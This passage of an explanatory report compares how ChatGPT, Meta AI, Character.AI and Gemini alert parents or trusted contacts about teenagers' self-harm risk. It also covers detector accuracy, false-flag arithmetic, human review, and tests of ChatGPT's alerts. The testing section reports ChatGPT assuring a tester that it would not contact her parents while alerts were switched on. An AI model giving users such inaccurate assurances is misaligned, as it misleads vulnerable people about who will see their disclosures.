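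The order of events for this feature is different from anything OpenAI describes for teenagers. When the detector flags a conversation, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify their contact, encourages them to get in touch with that person themselves, and suggests ways to begin. Trained reviewers then read the conversation and decide whether to send the alert. According to the help page, if the user gets no such notice, nobody will review the conversation or notify the contact.

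OpenAI's published sample alert names the user and says they "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". It explains that the recipient is getting the message as the user's trusted contact, links to tips on starting a conversation, and says the recipient is not responsible for keeping the user safe or acting as a counsellor. It ends by warning that the system may have misread the conversation and that the user may not feel this way now. It gives no other details, such as how often the subject came up or whether the user mentioned a plan.

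For someone with no training, this is a better message than a bare "serious concern about self-harm" because it discloses the chance of a mistake and tells the recipient what to do without asking too much. But it gives a friend in another city little help in deciding whether to phone tomorrow or drive there now.

The advance notice resembles the clinical practice of telling the patient first, but no clinician is present. A user who was quoting a song can call the contact and explain, though OpenAI describes no way to explain it to the reviewer. Someone who really is in danger can speak to the contact before the alert is sent. They could presumably also remove the contact in the settings during the review, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that would stop the alert. If the feature depends on consent, removing the contact should probably stop it, but then the alert could fail for the people most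 determined to hide that they are in danger.

OpenAI aims to review these cases in under an hour. This is the only figure any of the companies gives for alert speed, and it doesn't include the time until someone reads the message. Each user can have only one contact, so if that person is asleep, the alert waits until morning.

### Meta's topics and alerts

Meta gives parents a running summary and alerts. The summaries began in April 2026, when Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* announced them for parents who supervise teenagers' accounts in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Brazil, with other countries to follow. The Insights tab on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram lists up to ten topics from the week, drawn only from what the teenager asked Meta AI, the company's chatbot, in that app.

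Meta's help page lists sixteen possible topics, from Academics to Vehicles. A question about photosynthesis appears as Academics, and one about helping a friend whose siblings often ignore him appears as Relationships. Joel's week would probably appear as Academics for the chemistry, Entertainment for the football, Relationships for the boyfriend, and Health and Well-being for the wish to die.

A parent can tap a topic to see the categories within it, but Meta displays every category the topic could include, whether or not the teenager asked about it. Health and Well-being covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery, so the parents of a girl who asked about a sprained ankle will also see substance use listed. This protects Joel, because the categories under Relationships don't distinguish a break-up from a quarrel between friends. But it could needlessly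 frighten the girl's parents if they miss the explanation on the help page.

Meta shows the topic even when its chatbot declined to answer. Otherwise, the summary would omit questions about suicide, because Meta AI is supposed to respond to them by sending teenagers to other sources of help. Very short messages may not produce a topic. Meta doesn't explain which topics it leaves out when a teenager discusses more than ten in a week.

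In July 2026, Meta added parental alerts for suicide and self-harm. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* describes a dedicated detector that looks for conversations such as those in which a teenager makes a clear, even if subtle, reference to hurting themselves. Staff review every flagged chat before an alert goes out. Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary.

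OpenAI's reviewers, by contrast, have to identify a serious concern. If Joel had typed a verse about dying with no sign of whether he wrote it, a reviewer at OpenAI might reasonably not send an alert, while one at Meta should. An alert from Meta may mean only that a reviewer could not rule out danger. Parents need to know this when they read one, but Meta's announcement doesn't include sample wording. It mentions only that parents will also get expert advice on how to approach the conversation with their child.

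Meta says its staff will review every flagged chat "as we continue to improve our detection", and presents this as a safeguard for parents, who may find an alert distressing. The phrase leaves open whether staff will keep reading these chats once detection improves. If they stopped, fewer strangers would read teenagers' private chats, but nobody would check the software's flags before parents received an alert.

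In the announcement, Meta doesn't promise to send alerts within a particular time or say whether the teenager is told about them. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. They add to an older system that alerts supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searches Instagram for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time. By late October, Meta's alerts covered Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI, according to Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026).

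### Character.AI and Gemini

Character.AI's reports have become less revealing over time. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) reported that they began in March 2025 as a weekly email about a teenager's activity. In July 2026, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, stored a copy of the company's Safety Center, which describes a weekly report of the time spent and the characters the teenager talked to most. A list of characters can reveal a lot, because a parent who saw a romantic companion at the top could guess what the conversations were like without the transcript.

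Character.AI now shows parents only screen time. Its help article, as reproduced on k-ID's site, describes daily totals and a weekly digest, with no messages or other content. The teenager sends the invitation, and the adult has to prove their age. Either can disconnect, and the adult is notified if the teenager does. Under the July version, a teenager needed the parent's confirmation to stop sharing, so the change gives teenagers more control as well as more privacy.

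Under-18s have not been able to hold open-ended conversations with Character.AI's characters since 25 November 2025, according to the Australian online safety regulator eSafety, though they can still make videos and stories. This restriction removes many of the conversations an alert might have covered, at least for teenagers who give their real age.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Four days later, the service was still running, and the Hungarian article *Csődbe ment a Character.AI* (Képernyőidő, 2026) reported that forty American attorneys general wanted protection for users' confidential data and a chance to delete it before any sale. The company still held the conversations, however little of them parents could see, and a buyer might acquire them.

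Google has not released any alerts for Gemini. Parents can manage a child's access through Family Link, its parental control service. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reported that since April 2026 the chatbot has directed users who may be in crisis to a hotline. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026) describes text for an unreleased feature, found in the code of Google's Android app. A banner for the child reads, "Your parent will be notified if Gemini detects chats related to hurting yourself."

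The text's label in the code suggests that the banner would appear on the opening screen, before the child types anything. It would be the clearest example so far of conditional confidentiality in a chatbot, because the child would learn the limit before confiding. Schenck wonders whether it would also stop teenagers from mentioning self-harm. The experiments with doctors' promises suggest that some would hold back, but a teenager who learns about alerts only after one is sent has more reason to feel betrayed than one who was warned. Schenck found nothing showing what parents would receive, and Google may never release the feature.

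### The systems compared

| System | Trigger | Human review | What the recipient gets | What the user knows | Who can end it | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, parents | Serious self-harm concern, disordered eating, or action over violence | Yes for self-harm and eating; may differ for violence | Type of concern, action on the account, support links | Knows of the link; unclear for each alert | Either side; parent hears if the teenager unlinks | No current promise; "within hours" at launch |
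| OpenAI, Trusted Contact | Possible serious suicide risk | Yes, after notice to the user | Name, general reason, advice | Gets a notice before review | Either side | Aims to review in under an hour |
| Meta, topics | None; always on under supervision | None described | Up to ten broad topics | Sees the same topics | No separate switch described | Covers the last seven days |
| Meta, alerts | Possible self-harm risk, even if intent is ambiguous | Yes, for every flagged chat | Notice of possible risk, expert advice | Not stated | No separate switch described | No promise |
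| Character.AI | None; always on once linked | None described | Screen time | Sends the invitation | Either side | Daily totals, weekly digest |
| Gemini (unreleased) | Chats related to self-harm | Unknown | Unknown | Banner about alerts | Unknown | Unknown |

### A little about every teenager, or more about a few

Each topic summary reveals very little, but summaries cover every supervised teenager, while alerts affect only those who trigger them. In a group of 10,000 supervised teenagers, if one in a hundred wrote something during a year that led to an alert, the parents of all 10,000 would receive 100 alerts in total. If those parents also checked the topics every week, they would look at 520,000 summaries, nearly all of them about teenagers in no danger.

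The alerts also affect more teenagers than the 100 whose parents receive one. Reviewers read every flagged chat, including those they dismiss, so if they dismissed two flags for each one they passed on, they would read 300 conversations to send 100 alerts. A topic summary doesn't require anyone to read the chats, since software can assign the labels. Teenagers might therefore prefer the summary if their main fear is a stranger at the company reading their chats, though those more afraid of a parent finding out would probably prefer the alert.

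The alert is better than the summary for finding a child in danger. It notifies Joel's mother on the night he is in danger, without reporting his other conversations. With the summary, she has to spot the danger herself, using far less information than the detector has. But the summary doesn't depend on a detector or a reviewer recognising the danger. If both missed Joel's message, its topic might still appear in the summary, though few parents would see that as a reason to check on their child.

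The summary makes more sense as a way to start an ordinary conversation. Meta suggests that parents look at the topics with their teenager instead of alone. Its help page lists questions to ask, such as what has been on the teenager's mind about a topic. The teenager can steer the conversation and decide how much to explain.

A parent who has both alerts and weekly topics can learn more than either would reveal alone. If Meta alerted Joel's mother, she could open the Insights tab and find Relationships among the week's topics. Neither the alert nor the topic mentions a boyfriend, but together they might lead her to ask about one. Meta could prevent this by hiding the topics for a week after an alert, but Joel would know from their disappearance that his mother had received an alert.

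## How does software decide that a conversation is dangerous?

Before a company can alert Joel's mother, a detector has to pick his conversation out of millions. How well it does this depends largely on the examples its developers trained it on and the provider's threshold for flagging a conversation.

### Examples, scores and thresholds

In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) describe a small detector they built for mental health chatbots. They worked with psychologists to choose three labels: safe, self-harm and harm to others. The "safe" label covers many painful subjects, including depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma and remarks such as "I'm drowning in work". A model that learned only to spot talk of death would flag much of ordinary therapy.

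Dangerous messages are rare in real conversations, so the team had one language model play patients and another play the therapist in about 300 scenarios. A language model then labelled every patient message five times, and the team kept the majority label. This produced 5,812 messages, 38% of them labelled dangerous. The team trained an existing safety model on these messages and used the probability it gave to the label "unsafe" as its score.

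For the test, ten psychologists posed as patients in conversations with a therapy chatbot, and three others labelled their messages. About 42 of the 1,134 messages were dangerous. A detector's sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag.

With the threshold set to catch 90% of the dangerous messages, the better version of MindGuard wrongly flagged 3.1% of the harmless ones, which gives about 38 correct flags and 34 false ones. Lowering the threshold to catch 95% would find two more dangerous messages and add about 25 false flags. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a message is flagged.

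Labels from clinicians are expensive, so developers save them for testing where they can. In *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), clinicians labelled 1,020 examples for development and testing, and several language models voted on the labels for about 4,000 training examples. A developer can also skip training and have a general-purpose model apply a written policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies of this kind.

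Someone has to decide which messages count as unsafe, and people disagree. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians rechecked 794 messages from a public dataset and changed 7% of the labels, about half from safe to unsafe and half from unsafe to safe.

### A message, a conversation or an account

A detector that scores each message alone would catch Joel's statement that he wants to die. It can discard each message after scoring it, so it needs to store almost nothing. But suppose Joel writes, "Sam can have my guitar, I won't need it." Whether this is alarming or harmless depends on whether his previous message was about wanting to die or about a new guitar.

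MindGuard handles such cases by scoring each message together with the conversation so far. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes Sona, a wellness chatbot that has a language model assess the whole transcript after the conversation ends. A complete transcript gives the detector more information, but the flag comes later, possibly after Joel has put down his phone.

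Some dangers appear only across several conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, another mental health chatbot, who had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's detector raised no flag, but the chatbot itself recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

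To follow a danger over time, a provider has to keep some record of it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the company's "safety summaries", which are short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and presents them as a way to make ChatGPT's replies safer, not as a trigger for alerts. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own tests, so some contain mistakes, and a mistaken note about Joel could make his later messages look worse than they are.

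Sona's detector also receives summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but it can raise an alert only if the current conversation contains evidence too. This limit is sensible because otherwise one bad night could keep a person under suspicion for weeks.

### How accurate are the published detectors?

Nelson and colleagues tested a detector made by Verily, a health technology company, on 1,800 simulated messages. The detector missed 9 of the 900 crises and wrongly flagged 7 of the 900 harmless messages. The test was fairly easy because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the harmless ones were about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet. On 794 human-written messages from a public dataset, specificity (the share of harmless messages correctly left unflagged) fell from 99.2% to 85.9%.

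OpenAI's general moderation tool had a very different balance of errors in the same test. It wrongly flagged only one of the 1,800 messages but missed 523 crises, partly because its categories don't cover everything Verily counted as a crisis.

Indirect language is harder for most detectors. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a small open detector that screens a chatbot's replies for encouragement of suicide. The detector was nearly perfect on 1,200 synthetic examples but caught only about 89% of a smaller set of indirect and coded cases written by hand.

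*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on 662 longer conversations between chatbots and a simulated patient, which five psychologists labelled. The detector flagged 92% of the dangerous conversations and 15% of the safe ones. On average, it reacted about two turns after the psychologists first saw a risk, though in the typical conversation there was no delay.

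| Detector | What it scores | Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily (Nelson and colleagues) | One message | 1,800 simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Verily (Nelson and colleagues) | One message | 794 messages written by people | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| MindGuard (Farinhas and colleagues) | A message in context | 1,134 messages from role-play | 90%, by choice of threshold | 96.9% |
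| Sword Health (Areias and colleagues) | A conversation | 662 simulated conversations | 92% | 85% |
| Sona (Glasner and colleagues) | A whole transcript | 367 expert-labelled dialogues | 58 of 58 | 307 of 309 |
| Ash's audit tool (Stamatis and colleagues) | A whole conversation | 600 real conversations | 6 of 6 | 589 of 594 |

Sona's figures look best, but its set of 309 harmless dialogues excluded any with a warning sign short of a confirmed crisis, which are the cases a detector is most likely to get wrong. The Ash test was the most realistic because it used real conversations drawn at random, but only six of them were dangerous, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

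The Ash figures also describe a tool for auditing conversations afterwards, not the detector that runs while people are chatting. Among the conversations the audit tool flagged in a set of 20,000, the live detector had caught 456 and missed 80 that clinicians judged to be real cases. Even if all 456 were real, the live detector caught at most 85% of the real cases in that flagged group. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations.

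### Why most flags can be false

A detector's usefulness also depends on the base rate. The best-known estimate for a general chatbot comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to such signs, checked its definitions with outside experts and used those definitions to measure ChatGPT's traffic.

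OpenAI called this an initial analysis, warned that the figure might change materially, and gave no margin of error. The figure covers users of all ages, so the rate among teenagers could be quite different. Something so rare is also hard to measure. A detector with 99.9% specificity would flag 0.1% of users even if nobody were in danger, so an uncorrected count of 0.15% could consist mostly of mistakes.

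If the estimate is right, a provider with one million weekly users has 1,500 who show signs of suicidal planning and 998,500 who do not. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of the 1,500. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of everyone else, which is 9,985 people.

| Specificity | Correct flags | Missed cases | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
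| 99.9% | 1,350 | 150 | 999 | 57% |

The general formula is:

share correct = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

When danger is rare, the second term in the brackets is much larger than the first, so the share of correct flags depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. In the first row, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase that share only from 12% to 13%.

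Nelson and colleagues projected that 72% of the Verily detector's flags would be correct if 2% of messages showed a crisis. At OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, about 16% of the flags would be correct. With the lower specificity from the second dataset, only about 1% would be correct.

Those figures treat each person as a single case, but people send many messages. If a detector has 99.9% specificity per message and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, so specificity per person is only about 95% for that week. In practice errors cluster, because someone who writes horror stories will set off the detector repeatedly. A provider that quotes a specificity should still say whether it is per message or per person.

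Detection is easier on a chatbot for people in distress. In the random sample of Ash conversations, 1% contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At that base rate, about 48% of the flags from the detector in the first row would be correct.

### What human review costs

Human review can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers pass on 90% of the real cases and wrongly pass on 5% of the false flags. From the 11,335 flags in the first row, recipients would get 1,215 warranted alerts and about 499 false ones, so 71% of the alerts would be correct, compared with 12% of the flags. Reviewers would also dismiss 135 real cases, bringing the total missed to 285.

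To spare recipients false alarms, the provider's staff would read 9,985 harmless conversations in a week, about eight for every warranted alert. Joel's lyrics or a stranger's account of her divorce might be among them. The people wrongly flagged would lose some privacy, usually without knowing. With 99.9% specificity, staff would read only 999 harmless conversations. A better detector therefore protects users' privacy even when reviewers would have corrected its mistakes.

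Reviewers may also read more than the flagged message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that they assess the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. OpenAI limits their access and binds them to confidentiality. But Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

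At 100 million weekly users, the case in the first row would produce 1.1 million flags a week. If each took five minutes to review, the provider would need more than 2,300 full-time reviewers. OpenAI has described its reviewers of possible self-harm by teenagers as a small team, and the Pulitzer Center article portrays a tiny group that can't keep up. A provider with a small team has to set a much stricter threshold, leave flags waiting or find another way to reduce the number its staff must review.

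A second automated check is the obvious way to reduce false flags. Areias and colleagues use a slower model to re-examine each flagged message and rule out figures of speech and accounts of past events. On one public dataset, this raised specificity from 90.0% to 98.4% and lowered sensitivity only from 88.8% to 87.7%. Applied to the million users, it would protect privacy by removing about 84,000 false flags, but it would miss 16 more cases. The two models may also make some of the same mistakes.

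Sona's clinicians review alerts differently, by contacting the user. They completed 71 standard suicide assessments after alerts, most of which were triggered by a questionnaire rather than a conversation. Thirty assessments found no risk, 40 found a risk that was not immediate, and one found that the person was thinking of suicide at that moment. Someone reading transcripts could not have separated these groups as well. But in the study's second phase, the clinicians reached only 42% of the people who triggered an alert, and some of those they interviewed afterwards were surprised by the contact even though the app had warned them.

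Someone also has to read conversations that a detector did not flag to find out how many cases it misses. The clinicians who audited Ash read 344 conversations that the live detector had not flagged, of which 264 contained no risk, and then 600 chosen at random, of which 594 contained none. A company that let no one read unflagged conversations would protect its users' privacy but could not honestly state its detector's sensitivity.

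### Matching the threshold to the consequence

A conversation can justify showing a support banner without justifying an alert to a parent. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a detector on Claude.ai that only displays a banner with helplines and other support. It deliberately responds to fiction about suicide as well as to possible suicidal thoughts, and Anthropic's protocol extends it to people seeking help for someone else. If Joel were writing a short story about suicide for homework, he would see a banner he didn't need and scroll past it. If parental alerts used the same threshold, his mother would get a frightening message because of the story.

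Decision theory gives a rule for this. A provider should act when the probability of danger, p, multiplied by the good that acting does in a real case, exceeds 1 − p multiplied by the harm it does in a false one. In other words, p must be greater than:

harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Suppose a helpline banner does 200 times as much good for someone in danger as it does harm to someone who isn't. The provider should then show it whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. If a warranted alert to a parent does only three times as much good as a false one does harm, the provider should send it only when the probability exceeds 25%. In the example with 99% specificity, a flagged user has a 12% chance of being in danger, which is enough for the banner but not for the alert. After human review the chance is 71%, which is enough for the alert too.

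These ratios are guesses, and they would differ from family to family. A false alarm does little harm if the parent responds calmly, but a lot if it exposes a secret to a violent parent. A single threshold for all parents therefore relies on an assumption about how an average parent will respond.

The rule also requires a real probability, and a detector's raw score may not be one. About 38% of MindGuard's training messages were dangerous, while OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages in ordinary ChatGPT traffic show signs of suicidal thinking. In ordinary traffic, a score of 0.5 from such a detector probably means that the chance of danger is much lower than 50%. Developers can correct for this by checking what share of cases at each score are actually dangerous, but that again requires people to read conversations.

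### What can a "privacy-preserving classifier" mean?

This phrase could refer to at least three designs. Developers might have a classifier output only a label, train it without exposing the training data, or run it where nobody can read the input. The third design needs the user's own device or special hardware, and is part of the question of how to hide conversations from the company.

A label-only classifier reports "possible self-harm" and nothing else. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so a recipient learns little from each one, but many labels together can reveal a good deal. If Joel's mother received one every night, she could see when his mood worsened and match the dates to events she knew about. More detailed labels and written explanations reveal more each time. A language model that explains why it flagged a conversation helps the reviewer, but it may repeat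 Joel's remark about the break-up.

The provider still has the conversation, and the label may create a second sensitive record. If the provider deletes Joel's chat after 30 days but keeps the label "suicidal" for years, the messages that could show the label was a mistake will be gone.

Private training protects the people whose messages were used to train the detector. A trained model can retain traces of its examples, and an outsider can sometimes work out whether a particular text was among them. If the examples came from people in crisis, finding that a message was among them would be enough to suggest that its writer had been in crisis.

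One way to avoid this is to train on invented conversations, as Farinhas and colleagues did, but simulated patients may not write like a frightened 15-year-old. Ash's developers instead trained their detector on real usage, so the language is authentic, but the training relies on what distressed people wrote. Synthetic conversations can also contain traces of real people. Areias and colleagues, for example, based their simulated patients on accounts people posted on Reddit.

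The other way is to train on real messages with differential privacy, using a method Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. In ordinary training, each example shifts the model's internal numbers toward values that reduce its error on that example. The private method caps the size of each shift, adds the shifts together and mixes in random noise before changing the model. The noise is large enough relative to the cap that an observer can't tell with confidence whether any one example was in the training data.

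The developer has to decide what counts as one example. If Joel wrote 40 messages and the cap applies to each separately, the method hides any single message much better than it hides Joel. Capping his total contribution protects him as a person, but usually requires more noise, or more users to reach the same accuracy.

The noise added in private training barely affects phrases that thousands of people use, such as "I want to die", but it can drown out an expression that only two or three people in the training data used. The Ash user's private code of shapes and colours is an extreme case, since a detector could not learn it from that one person without also revealing something about them. Private training therefore makes the coded and unusual messages that detectors already miss even harder to learn.

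## Do alerts arrive when they should?

Even if a detector scores well on a test set, a parent may not get an alert. The parent's account has to be linked to the teenager's, a reviewer has to agree with the flag, and the message has to arrive in time to be useful. Outsiders can't observe these steps inside a company, so they pose as teenagers and check whether an alert arrives.

### The 2026 test of ChatGPT

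Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) is the full account of the tests that its Youth AI Safety Institute ran that summer. Common Sense Media is an American non-profit that reviews technology for families.

In one experiment, testers tried to find out how long a teenager has to talk about a crisis before ChatGPT alerts a parent. They opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, registered them to teenagers and linked each to a parent's account. On each account they played one of four invented girls: a bereaved 14-year-old who wants to end her life, a 13-year-old who self-harms, a 17-year-old who is restricting her food after residential treatment, and a 16-year-old who hides that she makes herself sick. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to 45 minutes, and up to an hour for two of the girls. All of them contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account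 received an alert.

Alerts did arrive during the institute's longer tests of how ChatGPT answers teenagers in distress. Before these tests, child psychiatrists decided which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline.

| Accounts | Use | Prompts that called for a crisis resource | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen, new | One conversation each, up to an hour | Not counted; all conversations explicit | 0 | None arrived |
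| One, before the August launch | 990 prompts over several weeks | 541 | 2 | Three hours; three days |
| One, after the launch | 450 prompts | 251 | 2 | Both within the hour |

The psychiatrists judged whether a teenager needed help, including for conditions such as psychosis and mania, while OpenAI alerts parents only about self-harm, disordered eating and violence. Parents also wouldn't want a separate email for every worrying message a teenager sends in one evening. Two alerts for 251 prompts therefore don't show that ChatGPT missed 99% of crises, though Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) invites a similar reading.

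The lack of follow-up is more worrying. After the launch, the parent account received one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, but no more after that, although the testers kept raising the same subjects. A parent who talked to their child after the first email and thought the worst was over would have had no reason to reconsider.

ChatGPT can also urge teenagers to talk to a parent or another adult, without disclosing anything itself. It urged them to talk to an adult in 94% of its replies to 201 crisis prompts after the launch, up from 87% before. But it named a hotline in only 23%, down from 33%. In *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI says its own larger-scale data show ChatGPT displaying hotlines to under-18s more often over the period. On one linked account, ChatGPT assured the tester that it would not contact her parents, even though alerts were switched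 on.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI objected that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. It told the institute, after reviewing a draft of the assessment, that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and it then mentioned the delay on its help page. A representative quoted by Tech Times UK said OpenAI uses the time to confirm the adult's identity, because linking a teenager to the wrong adult could be dangerous. That is a good reason for a delay, since sending an alert to an abusive stranger would be worse than sending no alert.

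The institute rechecked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its conclusions. Fowler (2026) wrote on the institute's behalf, in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, that alerts also failed "well beyond that window".

Neither report gives the number of test accounts on each side of the three-hour mark, which affects how strongly the missing alerts suggest a fault. Suppose ChatGPT alerts parents in half of such cases. If only two accounts had passed three hours, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither produced an alert, so the missing alerts would be weak evidence of a fault. If ten had passed it, the chance that none produced an alert would be about one in a thousand. Even that figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because the accounts shared testers and storylines and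 so were likely to fail together.

OpenAI's explanation also leaves parents with a problem. The testers believed they had linked every account before they started typing, and a parent could easily believe the same. A parent who links accounts because of a scare needs the alerts most on the first evening.

### Do alerts depend on an account's history?

The institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history, not on how serious a single conversation is. This is possible, since OpenAI's reviewers do consider behaviour over time in some cases. Joel has used ChatGPT for months, but mostly for chemistry. If the inference is right, the institute warns, a teenager like him may be no better protected than one with a new account. However, the institute did not test an account like his, and its results have several other explanations.

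The most obvious explanation is the linking delay, because the accounts with a long history had been linked for longer. The new accounts were also free, while the alerts shown in the assessment came from a paid account. Two of the four invented girls had eating disorders, and OpenAI did not switch on alerts for eating disorders until 10 September, partway through the testing. The institute doesn't date each conversation, so some may have taken place too early to trigger an alert.

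The long-used accounts also had far more chances to trigger an alert. Suppose every crisis conversation had a 5% chance of producing an alert, whatever the account's history. Fifteen new accounts with one crisis conversation each would produce no alerts almost half the time, while one older account with 40 would produce two on average. An unreliable detector that ignored account history could therefore produce roughly the pattern the institute saw.

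The institute's theory that weeks of sensitive conversations led to the alerts after the launch doesn't fit the email about suicide or self-harm well. That email came from a test on 28 August, three days after that round of testing began, so the account had little time to build up a history unless the testers had already been using it.

ChatGPT also changed during the tests, and the institute acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of the new teen mode from those of any change to the underlying model between July and September. The users were adults following a plan. A reviewer who saw an apparent teenager repeat the same forbidden question under different pretexts might have suspected a test, or read the conversation differently from a real one.

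A better experiment would randomly assign the same conversations to new and old accounts, both free and paid, all linked for at least a day. Some of the old accounts should contain only homework conversations. Until someone runs this experiment, the safest conclusion is that ChatGPT can miss explicit disclosures on new accounts, for reasons outsiders can't identify.

### Faster than before, and slower than a phone call

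The alerts that do arrive seem to come sooner than they used to. On 23 October 2025, a month after OpenAI introduced the alerts, Common Sense Media (2025) announced that they had frequently taken more than 24 hours in its tests. Robbie Torney, who leads the organisation's AI assessments, later said that they took between 24 and more than 48 hours, and that some never came.

Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* dates that testing to November 2025. Common Sense Media did publish an assessment that month, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), but it excluded parental notifications, so the reports of delayed alerts probably come from the October work.

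OpenAI's help page sets no deadline for alerts, but Lauren Jonas, the company's head of youth and families, told Engadget in August 2026 that OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt, after full-time employees have reviewed the flagged content. Both alerts after the launch met that target. Two alerts are too few to establish a typical delay, and an average would leave out the alerts that never arrive.

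The institute holds OpenAI to a higher standard, based on Sonar and Alongside, two services that American schools provide to students. When testers simulated crises on them for Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), a person phoned the account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. On Sonar, students text trained human coaches, and AI only suggests replies and flags concerns. Alongside uses a chatbot that alerts school staff when a student seems at risk.

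Sonar and Alongside both handle the disclosure much as a good clinician would. Sonar's coach told the student that someone was contacting their emergency contact, and kept talking with the student. Alongside explained that the school counsellor would see the student's answers to safety questions but not the earlier chat, and asked whether the student wanted to add a message.

These results come from one test account on Sonar and three on Alongside, so they show that a fast call is possible, but not how often it happens. Alongside also labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a counsellor glancing at the dashboard could have missed it.

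Sonar is fast because a human reads everything a student writes, which leaves students with less privacy. It serves about 25,000 young people, and each coach has around 15 active conversations at a time. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so OpenAI could not do this for everyone, even if users wanted strangers reading their conversations. It could copy Sonar's phone call, since only the small number of cases that pass review would need one. A call is harder to sleep through than an email, and Joel's mother could ask the caller questions.

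### The record of school monitoring software

Schools were using software to look for at-risk students long before chatbot companies began sending alerts. Gaggle scans what students write in school email and documents. GoGuardian's Beacon looks for signs of suicide risk in what students search for and type on school accounts and devices. Both alert school staff, who can usually see the words that triggered the alert and judge whether it was justified. Public school districts also keep records that journalists can request.

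Sharon Lurye of the Associated Press obtained such records from Lawrence, Kansas, for an investigation published in 2025. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms caused by homework. These mistakes got through even though Gaggle has people check what its software flags before it alerts a school. The alerts also covered matters such as drugs and sexual content, so the share of groundless alerts could be higher or lower for suicide alone.

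Lurye also reported that officers in Polk County, Florida, counted nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and that these alerts led to 72 involuntary psychiatric hospitalisations. A hospitalisation shows that someone took the alert seriously, though the student may not have been in danger.

Lawrence has about 10,000 students and Polk County more than 100,000, so Lawrence recorded over a hundred times as many alerts per student each year. Teenagers in Kansas and Florida don't differ that much in how troubled they are, so most of the difference must come from how each district set up the software and which alerts it counted. A company's total number of alerts is also hard to interpret without knowing its alert threshold.

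Gaggle has estimated that it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, and GoGuardian that Beacon protected more than 18,000 students from physical harm. Gaggle's figure is hard to believe if taken literally. Somewhat over 2,000 Americans of school age die by suicide each year, and Gaggle covers roughly one student in nine, so about 250 deaths a year would be expected among its students. If it saved more than 1,100 lives a year, its students would otherwise have died at several times the national rate. The company is probably counting students whose plans or threats alarmed someone, most of whom would have survived anyway. Some of them may still have got help they badly needed.

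Independent evidence is limited. For *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023), Lynsay Ayer and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, interviewed school staff, parents and others about these systems. Some staff described students they would not have identified without an alert. These accounts make it likely that alerts have helped some students, but they can't show how many, or whether spending the same money on counsellors would have helped more. The researchers found no study that had comprehensively examined whether the software helps prevent suicide, and little evidence about its accuracy.

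School records also leave out students the software missed. A district can count the homework essays that Gaggle flagged by mistake, but it finds out about a missed case only if the student tells someone, attempts suicide or dies.

### Why an alert without content is hard to audit

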